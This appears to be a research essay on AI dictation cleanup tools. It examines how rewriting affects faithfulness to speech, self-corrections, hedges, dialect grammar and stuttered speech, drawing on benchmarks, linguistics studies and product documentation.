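The main difficulty with this argument is that words can have a different effect on the page than they do aloud. Someone who hears "thirty, no, twenty five" understands that the speaker has dropped the first figure, but someone who reads it may think that the sender was careless or that the amount is in dispute. Even an exact transcript can therefore give a false impression of the speaker. A tool that keeps every word also still has to interpret the recording, because it must choose between "Lauren" and "Laurent" and decide where each sentence ends. And someone who has deliberately turned on cleanup has already asked for some changes.

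Both arguments are right about some edits. A spoken correction is direct evidence of what the speaker wanted, so following it is faithful to both the intention and the recording. The case for keeping the speaker's words is stronger when there is no such evidence, as with changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday". For everyday messages, a reasonable target is the content the speaker asserted, with any spoken corrections applied and as much of their stance and voice kept as possible. An apparent slip that the speaker didn't correct is a reason to flag the word, but not to change it silently.

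### Whether fluent text is less faithful

Many edits, such as deleting "um", make a text more fluent without making it less faithful to the content. Fluency and faithfulness conflict when an awkward phrase expresses doubt or reluctance, or when the tool can write a smooth sentence only by choosing between possible meanings. The practical question is how much harm these cases do overall.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence with GSR-Refine, a test based on Chinese recordings of spontaneous meetings, which contain many fillers, false starts and self-corrections. They used the same recordings to test level 1 and level 2 rewriting. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4, rated each system from 1 to 5 on fidelity (how well the text preserves the meaning) and fluency (how well it reads).

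| System | Fidelity (GPT-4o) | Fluency (GPT-4o) | Fidelity (DeepSeek-v4) | Fluency (DeepSeek-v4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleASR, a recogniser | 4.86 | 4.07 | 4.77 | 3.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.14 | 4.54 | 3.86 | 4.70 |
| UniGSR-Post | 4.45 | 4.95 | 4.29 | 4.74 |
| TeleASR plus a language model | 4.80 | 4.84 | 4.65 | 4.13 |

In GPT-4o's ratings, adding a language model after TeleASR raised fluency by 0.77 points and lowered fidelity by only 0.06. Gemini scored 0.47 points higher than TeleASR alone for fluency but 0.72 lower for fidelity, which suggests a steeper trade-off. That comparison is less fair because Gemini also does its own recognition, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap.

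DeepSeek-v4's ratings also show a small loss of fidelity for that combination, 0.12 points, but the two models' ratings differ sharply on its fluency. DeepSeek-v4 rated its fluency at 4.13, well below Gemini and UniGSR-Post and barely above the 4.10 it gave Qwen-ASR-0.6B, a model built for transcription. So a tool can come close to the best on both fidelity and fluency by GPT-4o's ratings, but the most fluent systems are still clearly less faithful by DeepSeek-v4's.

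Alibaba reports a similarly small loss of faithfulness from its own polishing, on an internal five-point scale. Polishing raised readability from 2.53 to 3.44 and lowered faithfulness from 3.51 to 3.44. A separate language model rewriting the same raw transcripts scored slightly better on both, with 3.51 for readability and 3.47 for faithfulness. The report on the previous generation, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), contains the same polishing scores, so they may not be new measurements of the current model.

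The raw transcript scored only 3.51 for faithfulness, which is odd. A record of every word should score close to 5, unless the recogniser made many mistakes or the raters were judging faithfulness to something other than the words. Alibaba doesn't define the scale, so we can't tell whether the raters were judging faithfulness to the words, the content or the intention.

### What the averages can hide

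Even an average loss of 0.07 points per message could include serious errors. Over 100 messages, it adds up to seven points. The tool might have dropped a "yeah" from seven messages, losing one point each time, or a "not" from two messages, losing three and a half points each time. In the second case, someone who dictates 50 messages a day would send about one badly wrong message every day.

The true number could be even higher, because a rewriter may fix recognition errors in some messages and damage others, and the average shows only the net effect.

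Combining several qualities into one score makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues average the two judges' ratings for fidelity, fluency and readability into an overall score, so two-thirds of it depends on how the text reads. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores slightly higher than TeleASR, 4.21 to 4.16, even though both judges rated it much lower for fidelity.

Counting the cleaned-up texts that contain a serious error would be more informative than an average score, because it would show users how often to expect a changed message. Alibaba did this kind of count for translations from Chinese dialects into Mandarin. An output failed if it changed any key information, such as a name, time, quantity or negation, or if its punctuation altered the meaning, but not if it had only harmless differences in wording. A language model scored the outputs and agreed with human judgements on 95% of a sample.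 On average across Shanghainese, Hakka and Cantonese, 88% of outputs passed. Translation is harder than removing "um", so this rate can't be used to estimate how often cleanup fails.

### Published rules for editing a user's text

If the rewriter in a dictation tool is a general-purpose language model, the model developer's rules also affect what it does. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, although OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully comply. The version of 27 October 2025 has a rule called "Avoid overstepping", which covers requests to transform a text, such as translating or reformatting it. Under this rule, the model should change only the aspects of the text that the user or developer asked it to change.

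OpenAI illustrates the rule with a request to add type labels to code that may contain a bug. The model should leave the bug alone. In a chat, it should also tell the user about the bug, but if another program will use the output directly, it should make no comment.

Dictation cleanup usually has no chat window, so a comment from the model would become part of the message. Under this rule, the model should keep "Tuesday" in the reply to Priya and add no comment. If the app had a separate place for comments, the model could keep the word and warn the speaker there.

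OpenAI also tells models to respect the letter and spirit of instructions. The model should consider what the user is trying to achieve. If that is unclear, it should make a safe guess where it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate, but avoid trivial questions. OpenAI mentions that a user might forget a "not". When the model suspects such a mistake, it should lean towards asking before it does anything that could have bad consequences.

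This is consistent with leaving "Tuesday" alone, because an instruction and a dictated message have different purposes. An instruction is addressed to the model, which must work out what the user intends in order to act. A dictated message is addressed to someone else, and the model's task is to edit it. Suppose a user says "cancel the Friday booking" but seems to have left out "don't". An assistant that manages bookings should check before acting on this as an instruction. But if the user is dictating a message to a hotel, the rule against overstepping favours leaving the words as they are.

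By default, OpenAI's models should not follow instructions that appear in quoted text. A developer can therefore pass the dictation to the model as quoted text and ask for cleanup, which gives the model a reason to write out a dictated question such as "What time is the meeting tomorrow?" instead of answering it.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A dictation tool that silently picks a reading looks confident even if the choice was close, so its errors fall into the worst category. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI says a model should mention its uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could have serious consequences. Under that rule, a tool would flag doubt over "fifteen" or "fifty" in a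 furniture order, but normally not over "a" or "the".

These rules don't settle how much rewriting a dictation app should request. "Avoid overstepping" is a default that protects a text from changes nobody asked for, and developers can override it. A developer who asks for a concise, professional version has asked the model to change the wording and probably the tone, but the speaker may never have seen that request.

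## Self-corrections and abandoned words

To apply a spoken correction, a tool has to work out which words the speaker has abandoned and what replaces them. *Preliminaries to a theory of speech disfluencies* (Shriberg, 1994) gives a standard account of how corrections are built, drawing on *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983). It divides a self-correction into three parts, shown here for "Send it Tuesday, no, Wednesday morning".

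| Part | Linguists' term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced | reparandum | Tuesday |
| Editing phrase | editing phase | no |
| Replacement | repair | Wednesday |

The speaker breaks off after "Tuesday", at the interruption point. As Shriberg (2001) explains in *To 'errrr' is human*, deleting the replaced words and the editing phrase leaves a fluent sentence. A tool could do this in four steps:

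1. Find the break. "Send it Tuesday" is already a complete instruction, so the "no" after it suggests that the speaker is changing something.
2. Find the editing phrase. Here it is "no", but it could be "um" or "I mean", or the speaker might say nothing at all.
3. Match the replacement to the earlier words. "Wednesday" is a day, so it replaces "Tuesday" and leaves "Send it" alone.
4. Delete "Tuesday" and "no", which gives "Send it Wednesday morning."

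The hardest step is often deciding how much of the earlier wording a correction replaces. In "Send it Tuesday morning, no, Wednesday", "Wednesday" might replace "Tuesday" or "Tuesday morning", and the recipient needs to know whether the morning deadline still holds.

Speakers don't always stop as soon as they say a wrong word. In one of Levelt's examples, someone says "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue". The mistake is "left", but the speaker continues for three syllables before going back to "from". A tool that deleted only "left" and "uh" would leave "Go from again to, from pink again to blue", which makes no sense.

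Listeners usually cope well with self-corrections. Levelt studied 959 repairs by Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. The editing phrase and the first word of the replacement almost always gave a listener enough information to connect the replacement to the original words. But the speakers were mostly talking about colours and directions, which are easier to match up than the contents of an email.

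Dictation may contain as many corrections as conversation, even if it contains fewer "ums". Shriberg counted about six disfluencies per 100 words in telephone conversations, but fewer than one when people spoke to a computer to plan air travel. Fillers, repetitions and false starts accounted for the difference. Speakers replaced one word with another at roughly the same rate in both settings.

### Changing course more than once

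Jiang and colleagues used four patterns of correction when they generated training examples for their rewriter. Applied to a delivery day, they look like this:

| Pattern | Speech | Finished text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Send it Wednesday. | Send it Wednesday. |
| A to B | Send it Tuesday, no, Wednesday. | Send it Wednesday. |
| A to B and back to A | Send it Tuesday, no, Wednesday, no, Tuesday. | Send it Tuesday. |
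| A to B to C | Send it Tuesday, no, Wednesday, wait, Thursday. | Send it Thursday. |

The examples with no correction matter because a rewriter trained only on corrections might learn to find one in every sentence. In the other three, a tool could get the right answer by keeping the last day mentioned. This fails if the speaker returns to an earlier day without naming it again, as in "Send it Tuesday, no, Wednesday, no, the first one was fine." The tool then has to restore "Tuesday," which the speaker had apparently abandoned.

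Repairs often come in groups. Levelt found 159 cases of two or more in the same utterance, which account for at least 318 of the 959 repairs. Not all of these groups resemble the last two patterns, because Levelt also counted some hesitations and repeated words as repairs, and repairs in the same utterance may concern different words.

### Words that only look like corrections

"No", "actually" and "wait" often introduce a correction, but they have other uses. Suppose a colleague asks whether Tuesday or Wednesday morning would suit, and the speaker dictates "Tuesday, no, Wednesday morning, yes." Here, "no" is the answer about Tuesday. If the tool treats it as a correction, it will write "Wednesday morning, yes", and the colleague won't learn that Tuesday doesn't suit.

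"Actually" can introduce a self-correction, but it can also mark a contrast or add emphasis. Jiang and colleagues' rewriter correctly kept the word in a test sentence about how people think Camden has bad clinics "but actually they're great". It correctly dropped the word, along with the false start before it, where the speaker says "we tried to, uh, sort of... actually we shifted to" a different method.

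A third sentence is harder to classify because it could be a slip of the tongue or an accurate report of a mistaken belief. The speaker thought a flight was three and a half hours late, then says "oh no, it's just a short delay". The reference text keeps both statements and shortens "oh no" to "no". The rewriter also kept both, but it started a new sentence with "Oh no", which makes the speaker sound dismayed that the delay is short.

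Additions can also resemble corrections. "Invite Sam, oh wait, Priya" could mean Priya instead of Sam, or Priya as well. If the tool wrongly deletes Sam, the message still reads naturally and Sam doesn't get an invitation, so leaving both names in is safer.

### When deleting words isn't enough

In "two tickets to Paris, I mean three", the speaker probably wants three tickets to Paris. Deleting words isn't enough to fix the sentence, because "three" comes at the end. The tool has to move it to where "two" was. In a longer order, such as "two tickets to Paris and two to Lyon, I mean three", the right place may be unclear, because the new number could apply to Lyon, to Paris or to both.

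Abandoned words can also contain something the rest of the sentence needs. If the tool deletes everything before the replacement, "Send Laurent the invoice, no, send him the receipt" becomes "Send him the receipt," and the reader can't tell who "him" is. The right text is "Send Laurent the receipt."

*Mind the Pause* (Kumar, Gain and Ekbal, 2026) makes a similar objection to systems that label disfluent words and simply delete them, arguing that this often damages grammar and meaning. The paper's own system, for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, labels the words and then gives the labels to a language model, which writes out the whole sentence.

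Their labelling model did much worse on real speech than on invented examples. On sentences with artificially added disfluencies, which native speakers had edited to sound natural, it got 84% to 86% of sentences entirely right. On transcripts of real interviews, it got 63% right in Hindi, 50% in Marathi and 33% in Bengali. Jiang and colleagues wrote most of their test speech by adapting clean sentences, so their scores may also be higher than they would be on real speech.

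### Corrections in live text

Live text makes corrections harder because people often pause just before they correct themselves, and Jiang and colleagues' live version uses pauses to help decide where one segment ends and the next begins. A segment can therefore end between a mistake and its correction:

- I want to go to Beijing
- oh no, Shanghai

A rewriter that processes one segment at a time will write "Beijing" and then receive "oh no, Shanghai" without the word it corrects. If it processes both segments together, it can replace "Beijing" with "Shanghai" in the text on the screen.

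Jiang and colleagues tested how much context the rewriter needs by giving it one, two or three segments at a time and comparing the results with those of a version that waited for the whole utterance. Both columns of scores are out of 100. The first covers self-corrections and explanations throughout the test set, and the second covers only the 47 recordings with spoken spellings or explanations.

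| Context | Corrections and explanations | Recordings with explanations | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One segment | 36.17 | 19.43 | 11.28 |
| Two segments | 65.08 | 55.06 | 11.70 |
| Three segments | 70.47 | 74.00 | 12.15 |
| Whole utterance | 72.83 | 75.20 | 9.59 |

A second segment nearly doubled the score for corrections and explanations. The third helped most with spelling hints, which can come some time after the name they explain, and also helped with repeated corrections. In one example, a speaker names Beijing South Railway Station, changes it to Beijing West and then to Beijing Chaoyang. With one segment, both abandoned stations stayed in the text. With two, the rewriter removed Beijing West but left Beijing South, and with three it kept only Beijing Chaoyang.

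The scoring gives partial credit for a tidy sentence with the wrong final value, so these figures aren't success rates. The recordings are also short, averaging about 17 seconds, so three segments may cover much of an utterance. Someone dictating a long email might return to the delivery day several paragraphs later, when the rewriter can no longer change the original words. Waiting until the speaker has finished avoids that problem, but then the speaker can't see the text appear as they talk.

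### Deleting too much

A rewriter that removes abandoned words may also delete words the speaker wanted. *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones* (Teleki, Janjur and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called DRES (Disfluency Removal Evaluation Suite) to measure this. The researchers gave language models accurate transcripts of telephone conversations in which annotators had already identified the disfluent words. The models had to delete those words and leave everything else unchanged. The test used no speech recogniser, so any wrong deletion came from the language model.

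DRES uses two measures:

Precision = disfluent words deleted / all words deleted

Recall = disfluent words deleted / all disfluent words

In "Send it Tuesday, no, Wednesday morning", the model should delete "Tuesday" and "no". If it writes "Send it Wednesday", it has also deleted "morning", so recall is 100% but precision is 67%. If it writes "Send it Tuesday, Wednesday morning", it has deleted only "no", so precision is 100% but recall is 50%.

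GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did fairly well on both measures. Models trained to reason before answering, including OpenAI's o4-mini, tended to delete too many fluent words. Teleki and colleagues attribute this to a preference for restating the gist over preserving the wording. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same family but usually had the same tendency to delete too much or too little. Developers therefore can't assume that a bigger or more capable model will edit more carefully.

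The results are probably somewhat less worrying for dictation than they look. Most models did better when the researchers split the long conversations into passages of about four sentences, which is closer to the length of a dictated message. DRES also treats rewording as an error, so some of the words counted as deleted may have been harmlessly paraphrased. And the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

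Additional training on the task raised GPT-4o-mini's combined score for precision and recall from the mid-70s to the mid-90s, but made the model worse at unrelated tests of mathematics and general knowledge. That loss is acceptable for a model that only cleans up dictation, as long as it can still recognise names and technical terms.

The models in DRES were better at removing false starts and self-corrections than at removing "uh" or "you know". False starts and self-corrections are more important to remove, because a stray "uh" does little harm. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) added different disfluencies to clean transcripts and had four language models translate them into eight languages. Fillers and phrases such as "you know" had no measurable effect on an automatic quality score, while false starts and self-corrections lowered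 it by three to four points. But the scoring model was trained mostly on fluent text, so part of the drop may reflect its unfamiliarity with broken sentences.

### When abandoned words should survive

The recipient of an everyday message rarely needs to know that the speaker first said "Tuesday". Abandoned words are worth keeping when the reader would benefit from knowing that the speaker changed them.

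Testimony is the clearest case for keeping self-corrections. If a witness says "The car was red, no, blue", changing it to "The car was blue" makes the witness sound more certain than they were, and a lawyer may want to ask about the hesitation.

Some evidence suggests that cleanup changes how readers judge a speaker's feelings. Züfle and colleagues asked 18 people to rate the emotions in 80 excerpts from telephone conversations on a scale from 0 to 5. Readers of the cleaned transcripts rated sadness 0.29 points higher and fear 0.21 points higher than readers of the transcripts with disfluencies. They also agreed more often on whether the main emotion was positive or negative (67% against 61%), though their agreement doesn't show they were right. The effects were small, and a smaller share of the emotions these readers named were negative. The researchers removed fillers and abandoned words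 together, so we can't tell from this study which mattered.

In a negotiation, whether the tool should delete abandoned words depends on whether the other side heard them. Someone dictating an offer might say "We can pay forty, no, thirty-five thousand." The tool should delete the first figure, because leaving it in would reveal that the speaker had considered paying more. But if the speaker says this on a call, the other side hears "forty" and may try to hold them to it, so the transcript should keep both figures.

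Corrections to a dose are harder to handle. "Start her on 50, no, 25 milligrams" should normally become "Start her on 25 milligrams", since a note with both numbers could lead someone to give the wrong dose. But if a clinician says "Go up to 50 milligrams, no, her kidneys are poor, stay at 25", the higher dose may have been a slip or an option the clinician considered and rejected. A rejected option could matter to the next doctor who thinks about raising the dose. The tool can safely write "stay at 25 milligrams" and the reason, but only the clinician can say whether the note should also include the rejected dose. Keeping the original dictation available beside the note makes that decision easier.

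## Words that look like mistakes but carry meaning

Cleanup can also remove words that look like clutter or bad grammar, even though the speaker never took them back. "Maybe" can look like padding even when it shows how sure the speaker is. A verb form that is wrong in standard English may be correct in the speaker's dialect. When someone who stutters repeats a word, the tool has to decide whether they meant to say it twice.

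### One message at four levels

Wispr Flow's *How to Use Auto Cleanup (Beta)*, dated 29 April 2026, shows how one spoken message would look at four levels of editing. None keeps everything, High rewrites most freely, and Medium was the default. The speaker asks a friend, Joey, whether they are "still on for coffee or?" and then suggests a change of plan. These are the parts of the message that matter most:

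| Level | The suggestion | The traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | I think we maybe should leave earlier | there might um be traffic |
| Light | I think we should leave earlier | There might be traffic |
| Medium | We should leave earlier | there might be traffic |
| High | Let's leave early | to beat traffic |

The speaker hedges three times. "I think" presents the suggestion as an opinion, "maybe" makes it more tentative, and "might" leaves open whether there will be any traffic.

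Wispr describes its Light level as cleaning up filler words and grammar. Light removes the "um", but it also removes "maybe", which is not a filler. If the word order was the problem, changing it to "maybe we should leave earlier" would have fixed it. Medium then drops "I think", and High drops "might". The phrase "to beat traffic" presupposes, or treats as given, that there will be traffic. Even "Let's not leave early to beat traffic" presupposes this.

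Some smaller changes are easy to miss. The trailing "or?" gives Joey an easy way to say that coffee is off, and every level except None deletes it. Changing "earlier" to "early" removes the comparison with the time they had already agreed, so Joey might not realise that the plan has changed.

Wispr wrote that Auto Cleanup "preserves your meaning at every level". It advised anyone uncomfortable with rephrasing to use Light or None, but in its own example Light still removes "maybe".

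The best defence of the company's statement is that "meaning" refers to what the speaker is trying to get across. Wispr adds that "the intent stays the same", and in all four versions the speaker suggests leaving sooner because of traffic and asks what Joey thinks. People also hedge to be polite. Someone who is certain they should leave earlier may still say "I think we maybe should" to avoid sounding bossy, and the question at the end also softens the suggestion. Little is at stake here either, since they will only be early for coffee if the traffic is light.

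This defence works for the coffee message, but the same edits could do harm in other messages. For example, a nurse might dictate "I think we maybe should stop the blood thinner, there might um be a bleed." Similar edits at Medium would give "We should stop the blood thinner; there might be a bleed." At High, the result might be "Let's stop the blood thinner because of the bleed", and a doctor would think someone had found a bleed. Wispr made no exception for such messages in its statement. The level also applied to every dictation, so a nurse who chose High for chatting with friends would have had it at work too.

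TalkWriter's *AI Polish Settings* also says that "content and meaning are preserved", but its own example removes the word "probably". OpenWhispr, by contrast, warns that the text occasionally "isn't quite what you said".

### How Wispr's levels changed

Wispr soon had trouble with the new setting. The four levels launched on 24 April, according to Wispr Flow's *What's new*. On 4 June the company wrote that Auto Cleanup might have affected other settings, and said it was testing a rollback. On 24 June it reported that older models had been handling some dictations and that one of them changed words too aggressively. On 9 July it said it had fixed the biggest cause of recent accuracy problems, an Auto Cleanup setting that was "too aggressive for some users".

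By 10 November Wispr Flow listed only None, Light and Medium, with Light as the default. Anyone who had chosen High now sees Medium selected. The November page omits the coffee example and the promise about meaning, so users can't tell from it whether Light would still drop "maybe". An undated version of Wispr Flow's *How to Use Auto Cleanup (Beta)* on the company's main help site says only that the feature isn't available yet, which contradicts the November page.

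Under Wispr's published rule for self-corrections, Flow leaves the words in unless it's clear that the speaker was correcting themselves. A similar rule for hedges would keep "maybe" unless the speaker had clearly withdrawn it, but the November page doesn't include one.

In a help page for Android users from the same month, Wispr Flow acknowledges that its software can mistake meaningful words for filler. Its examples are a "so" at the start of a sentence, deliberate repetition and emphasis. In "So we're cancelling the trip", the "so" shows that the cancellation follows from what came before. Without it, a reader might take the cancellation as unrelated news.

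Some users want finer control. On the website Product Hunt, someone who had dictated more than 70,000 words in a month complained, "I choose words carefully and AI substitutes its own preference." They asked for a slider from literal transcription to free rewriting, and Kothari, of Wispr, replied that the company was working on something like that. A slider would help, but it would adjust hedges along with every other kind of edit. Someone who wants shorter sentences with every "maybe" kept would need a separate setting for hedges.

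### Why models strengthen claims

Language models also tend to strengthen claims when they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) analysed 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models and looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as changing "the treatment was effective in these patients" to "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

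Instructions to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, so adding "preserve the meaning" to a rewriter's prompt may not stop it from removing hedges.

These rates don't apply directly to dictation. The models were shortening long texts, newer models may behave differently, and a rewriter that only adds punctuation is unlikely to drop "might". But a rewriter that has to make a message concise may also drop hedges, because the sentence usually still reads well without them.

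A simple check on the rewriter can miss these losses. talk_core, a component of an open-source dictation tool, compares the rewritten text with the transcript and rejects the rewrite if too much has changed. The comparison ignores common conversational words in both, including "you", "know", "like", "so", "well", "I" and "mean", so the rewriter can drop "you know" when it is filler. But according to a comment in the code, the check would also accept "do the way" as a rewrite of "do you know the way". Similarly, it could accept "the second design" as a rewrite of "I like the second design".

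The check permits these deletions but doesn't require them. It still shows why a tool can't identify filler from a list of words. "Like" is filler in "it was, like, huge" and the main verb in "I like the second design", so the tool has to look at how the speaker used it.

### What "um" tells a listener

"Um" gives listeners information, though it may seem the safest word to delete. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) argues that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words that speakers use to announce a delay, "uh" for a short one and "um" for a longer one.

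"Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking" relies mainly on 50 face-to-face conversations between British adults, mostly academics, recorded between 1961 and 1976. Speakers who didn't know they were being recorded produced 3,904 fillers. A further delay followed 61% of the "um"s and 29% of the "uh"s.

Clark and Fox Tree also examined 63 calls to answering machines, which are closer to dictation because nobody replies. The callers used 319 fillers in about 5,000 words, more than six per 100. They can't have been saying "um" just to stop someone interrupting. A person dictating is talking to a machine but composing a message for a person, so dictation could resemble these calls or the much more fluent speech in Shriberg's travel-planning recordings.

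A delay doesn't always mean doubt. In Clark and Fox Tree's examples, speakers say "um" while they search for a word, prepare to correct themselves or decide what to say next. The listener has to work out the reason from the context.

When someone is answering a question, the reason is often that they are unsure. In an experiment by Smith and Clark (1993), 25 students each answered 40 general-knowledge questions in conversation, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. The correct answers were single words, so students didn't have to plan a sentence. Clark and Fox Tree report how long they took from the end of the question to the final answer:

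| Filler before the answer | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.23 |
| Uh | 2.65 |
| Um | 8.83 |

Students who said "um" took about four times as long to answer as those who used no filler, while "uh" made little difference. They seem to have sensed how hard the search would be before they found the answer.

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners notice this. They repeated the question-answering experiment and played the recorded answers to other people, who judged how well each speaker knew the subject. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a long delay or ended with rising intonation.

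Brennan and Williams then edited the recordings so that the delay lasted one or five seconds and contained either silence or a filler. An answer sounded less certain after a filler than after silence. The effect reversed when the speaker gave no answer. "Um, I don't know" suggested the speaker nearly knew, while a quick "I don't know" suggested they had no idea.

Researchers still disagree about some of the details. Brennan and Williams found no sign that listeners interpret "uh" and "um" differently, which counts against part of Clark and Fox Tree's later theory. Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* tested the theory on a large collection of American telephone calls. Clark and Fox Tree replied in Language Log's *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um* that silence followed "um" 74% of the time in those calls and "uh" 49% of the time. The gap was smaller than in the British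 conversations, but in the same direction. They added that their theory is about delays, which can include another "um" as well as silence.

It is also unclear whether speakers say "um" deliberately. Kraljic and Brennan (2005) proposed three tests for a deliberate signal: speakers produce it regularly, listeners can interpret it, and speakers vary it depending on what they want to convey. The evidence for the first two is stronger than for the third. Whether the "um" is deliberate matters less for cleanup, because a listener can learn something from it even if the speaker didn't mean it as a signal.

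Deleting "um" is still a sensible default for everyday messages. A reader can't hear how long the pause was, and someone dictating often stops to think about wording rather than about whether a claim is true. A tool also shouldn't turn "um" into "I think", because that would express a doubt the speaker may not have had.

But once the pauses, fillers and intonation are gone, words like "maybe" and "might" matter more because they are the only signs of doubt left. A tool that removes "um" and "maybe" together, as Light did in the coffee message, removes both the hesitation a listener would hear and the word that would convey it in writing.

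### Dialects with different grammar

A tool that corrects grammar has to identify which grammar the speaker is using. In African American English, a dialect with its own consistent rules, "he be working" means that he usually or repeatedly works, not that "he is working". Linguists call this habitual "be".

| African American English | Closest standard English |
|---|---|
| He working. | He is working now. |
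| He be working. | He is usually working. |
| He BEEN working. | He has been working for a long time. |

Suppose a manager asks whether Andre is reliable, and a colleague dictates "Yeah, he be working." The colleague means that Andre works steadily. If the tool changes this to "Yeah, he's working," the manager learns only that Andre is at work now.

An experiment by Jackson and Green (2005) shows that even young children know the difference. They showed children a picture in which Elmo is eating cookies and Cookie Monster, who is ill, is not. When they asked "Who be eating cookies?", children who spoke African American English tended to choose Cookie Monster, who usually eats cookies. Children who didn't speak the dialect tended to choose Elmo.

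Rickford (1975) asked people whether a woman was still married if someone said "She BEEN married," where the capitals mark stress. Of 25 Black respondents, 23 said yes, compared with 8 of 25 white respondents. A text-only rewriter can't detect the stress. If it changed the sentence to "She was married," it would suggest that the marriage had ended, the opposite of what most of the Black respondents understood.

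A tool could accurately translate "he be working" as "he's usually working", but this requires knowledge of the dialect, and the speaker may not want a translation. They might want their own voice in a message to a friend and standard English in a job application. The choice can matter because readers and software may judge dialect unfairly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs based on their wording alone. In either style, the text should make clear that the work is regular.

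According to *What to expect from Flow*, Wispr Flow's cleanup keeps Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English, instead of translating it into English. The page doesn't give a similar rule for dialect grammar. On Android, Flow changes "gonna" to "going to", which keeps the meaning but makes the speaker sound more formal.

### Errors before cleanup begins

A rewriter can't preserve dialect grammar that the speech recogniser has already transcribed wrongly. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognisers have improved since then, so these figures don't describe current products.

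Martin and Tang (2020) found that recognisers made more errors on habitual "be", and on the words around it, than on other uses of "be". If the recogniser turns "he be working" into "he'd been working", a text-only rewriter receives a grammatical sentence with no sign of the error.

Accuracy can also vary by accent because of ordinary software faults. In June 2026 Wispr reported that its software hadn't always sent UK English and Swiss German speech "to the right place", which made transcripts worse for those users until the company fixed the problem. Wispr still expects quality to vary across the more than 100 languages it supports, and says transcription is less reliable when speakers mix languages.

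People make similar mistakes with unfamiliar dialects. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters on 83 recorded sentences of African American English. Reporters need 95% accuracy for certification, but these reporters got 82.9% of words right and transcribed 59.5% of sentences without an error. About 31% of the transcriptions changed who was involved, what happened, when or where. One reporter heard "He don't be in that neighborhood" and wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood."

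Jones and colleagues also asked the reporters to paraphrase the sentences in standard English, and only about a third of the paraphrases were accurate. This is the more worrying result for cleanup, because a rewriter also has to paraphrase, and if it misunderstands the grammar it can get the meaning wrong even from a perfect transcript.

The test may overstate how often reporters make mistakes in court. Reporters in the test heard isolated sentences, whereas at a trial they have the rest of the testimony for context and can ask a witness to repeat something. But many dictated messages are also short, and a tool won't request clarification if it doesn't detect its error.

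### The "lawyer dog" case

In State v. Demesme, a 2017 Louisiana case, a disputed phrase affected whether prosecutors could use a suspect's statements. During a police interview, Warren Demesme said that if the officers thought he did it, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". "Dog", or "dawg", is a casual form of address, like "mate", so most people would write "a lawyer, dog" and understand that he was asking for a lawyer.

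The lower courts refused to exclude Demesme's statements, and the Louisiana Supreme Court declined to review that decision. It gave no majority opinion and did not rule that Demesme was asking for a dog, although many news reports suggested it had understood him that way. One judge, Scott Crichton, wrote separately that the "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" didn't require the police to stop the interview. He didn't say whether the problem was "dog" or the "if" at the start of the sentence.

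Crichton relied on Davis v. United States (1994), in which the US Supreme Court held that police may continue questioning unless a suspect clearly asks for a lawyer. The Court found that "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" wasn't clear enough. A rewriter that dropped "maybe", as Light did in the coffee message, would make this ambiguous remark much closer to a request.

Leaving the comma out of Demesme's sentence makes a plain request look strange, but rewriting the sentence as "I want a lawyer" removes the condition at the start, which a court might consider important. Court transcripts have their own rules about verbatim wording, but police officers and lawyers also dictate notes and emails about what people said.

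### Stuttered speech

People who stutter may repeat a sound or word, stretch out a sound, or have a block, when they are briefly unable to produce a sound. Dictation software can mistake a repeated sound for extra words and a block for the end of the message.

*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter. They wanted to use speech recognition, but it often cut them off, misunderstood them or produced text that didn't match what they intended to say. In a second study, 91 people who stutter recorded commands and dictation. The researchers adjusted when the system stopped listening, how it chose between possible words and how it handled repetitions. These changes reduced cut-offs by 79.1% and lowered the word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%. Many of the original errors therefore came from design choices that developers could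 change.

Long silences can also lead a recogniser to invent text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of transcriptions by OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Recordings with more silence were more likely to have them. Blocks in stuttered speech could create similar silences, but the study compared people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, so it doesn't give a rate for people who stutter.

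Repetitions may be harder for speech models than fillers. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou et al., 2025) added different disfluencies to 2,300 spoken questions and measured how much of its normal accuracy each system kept. Whisper combined with GPT-4o kept 96% of its accuracy on questions with fillers, but 83% on questions with repeated sounds or words. Speech models with more than 8 billion parameters averaged 92% and 83%, respectively.

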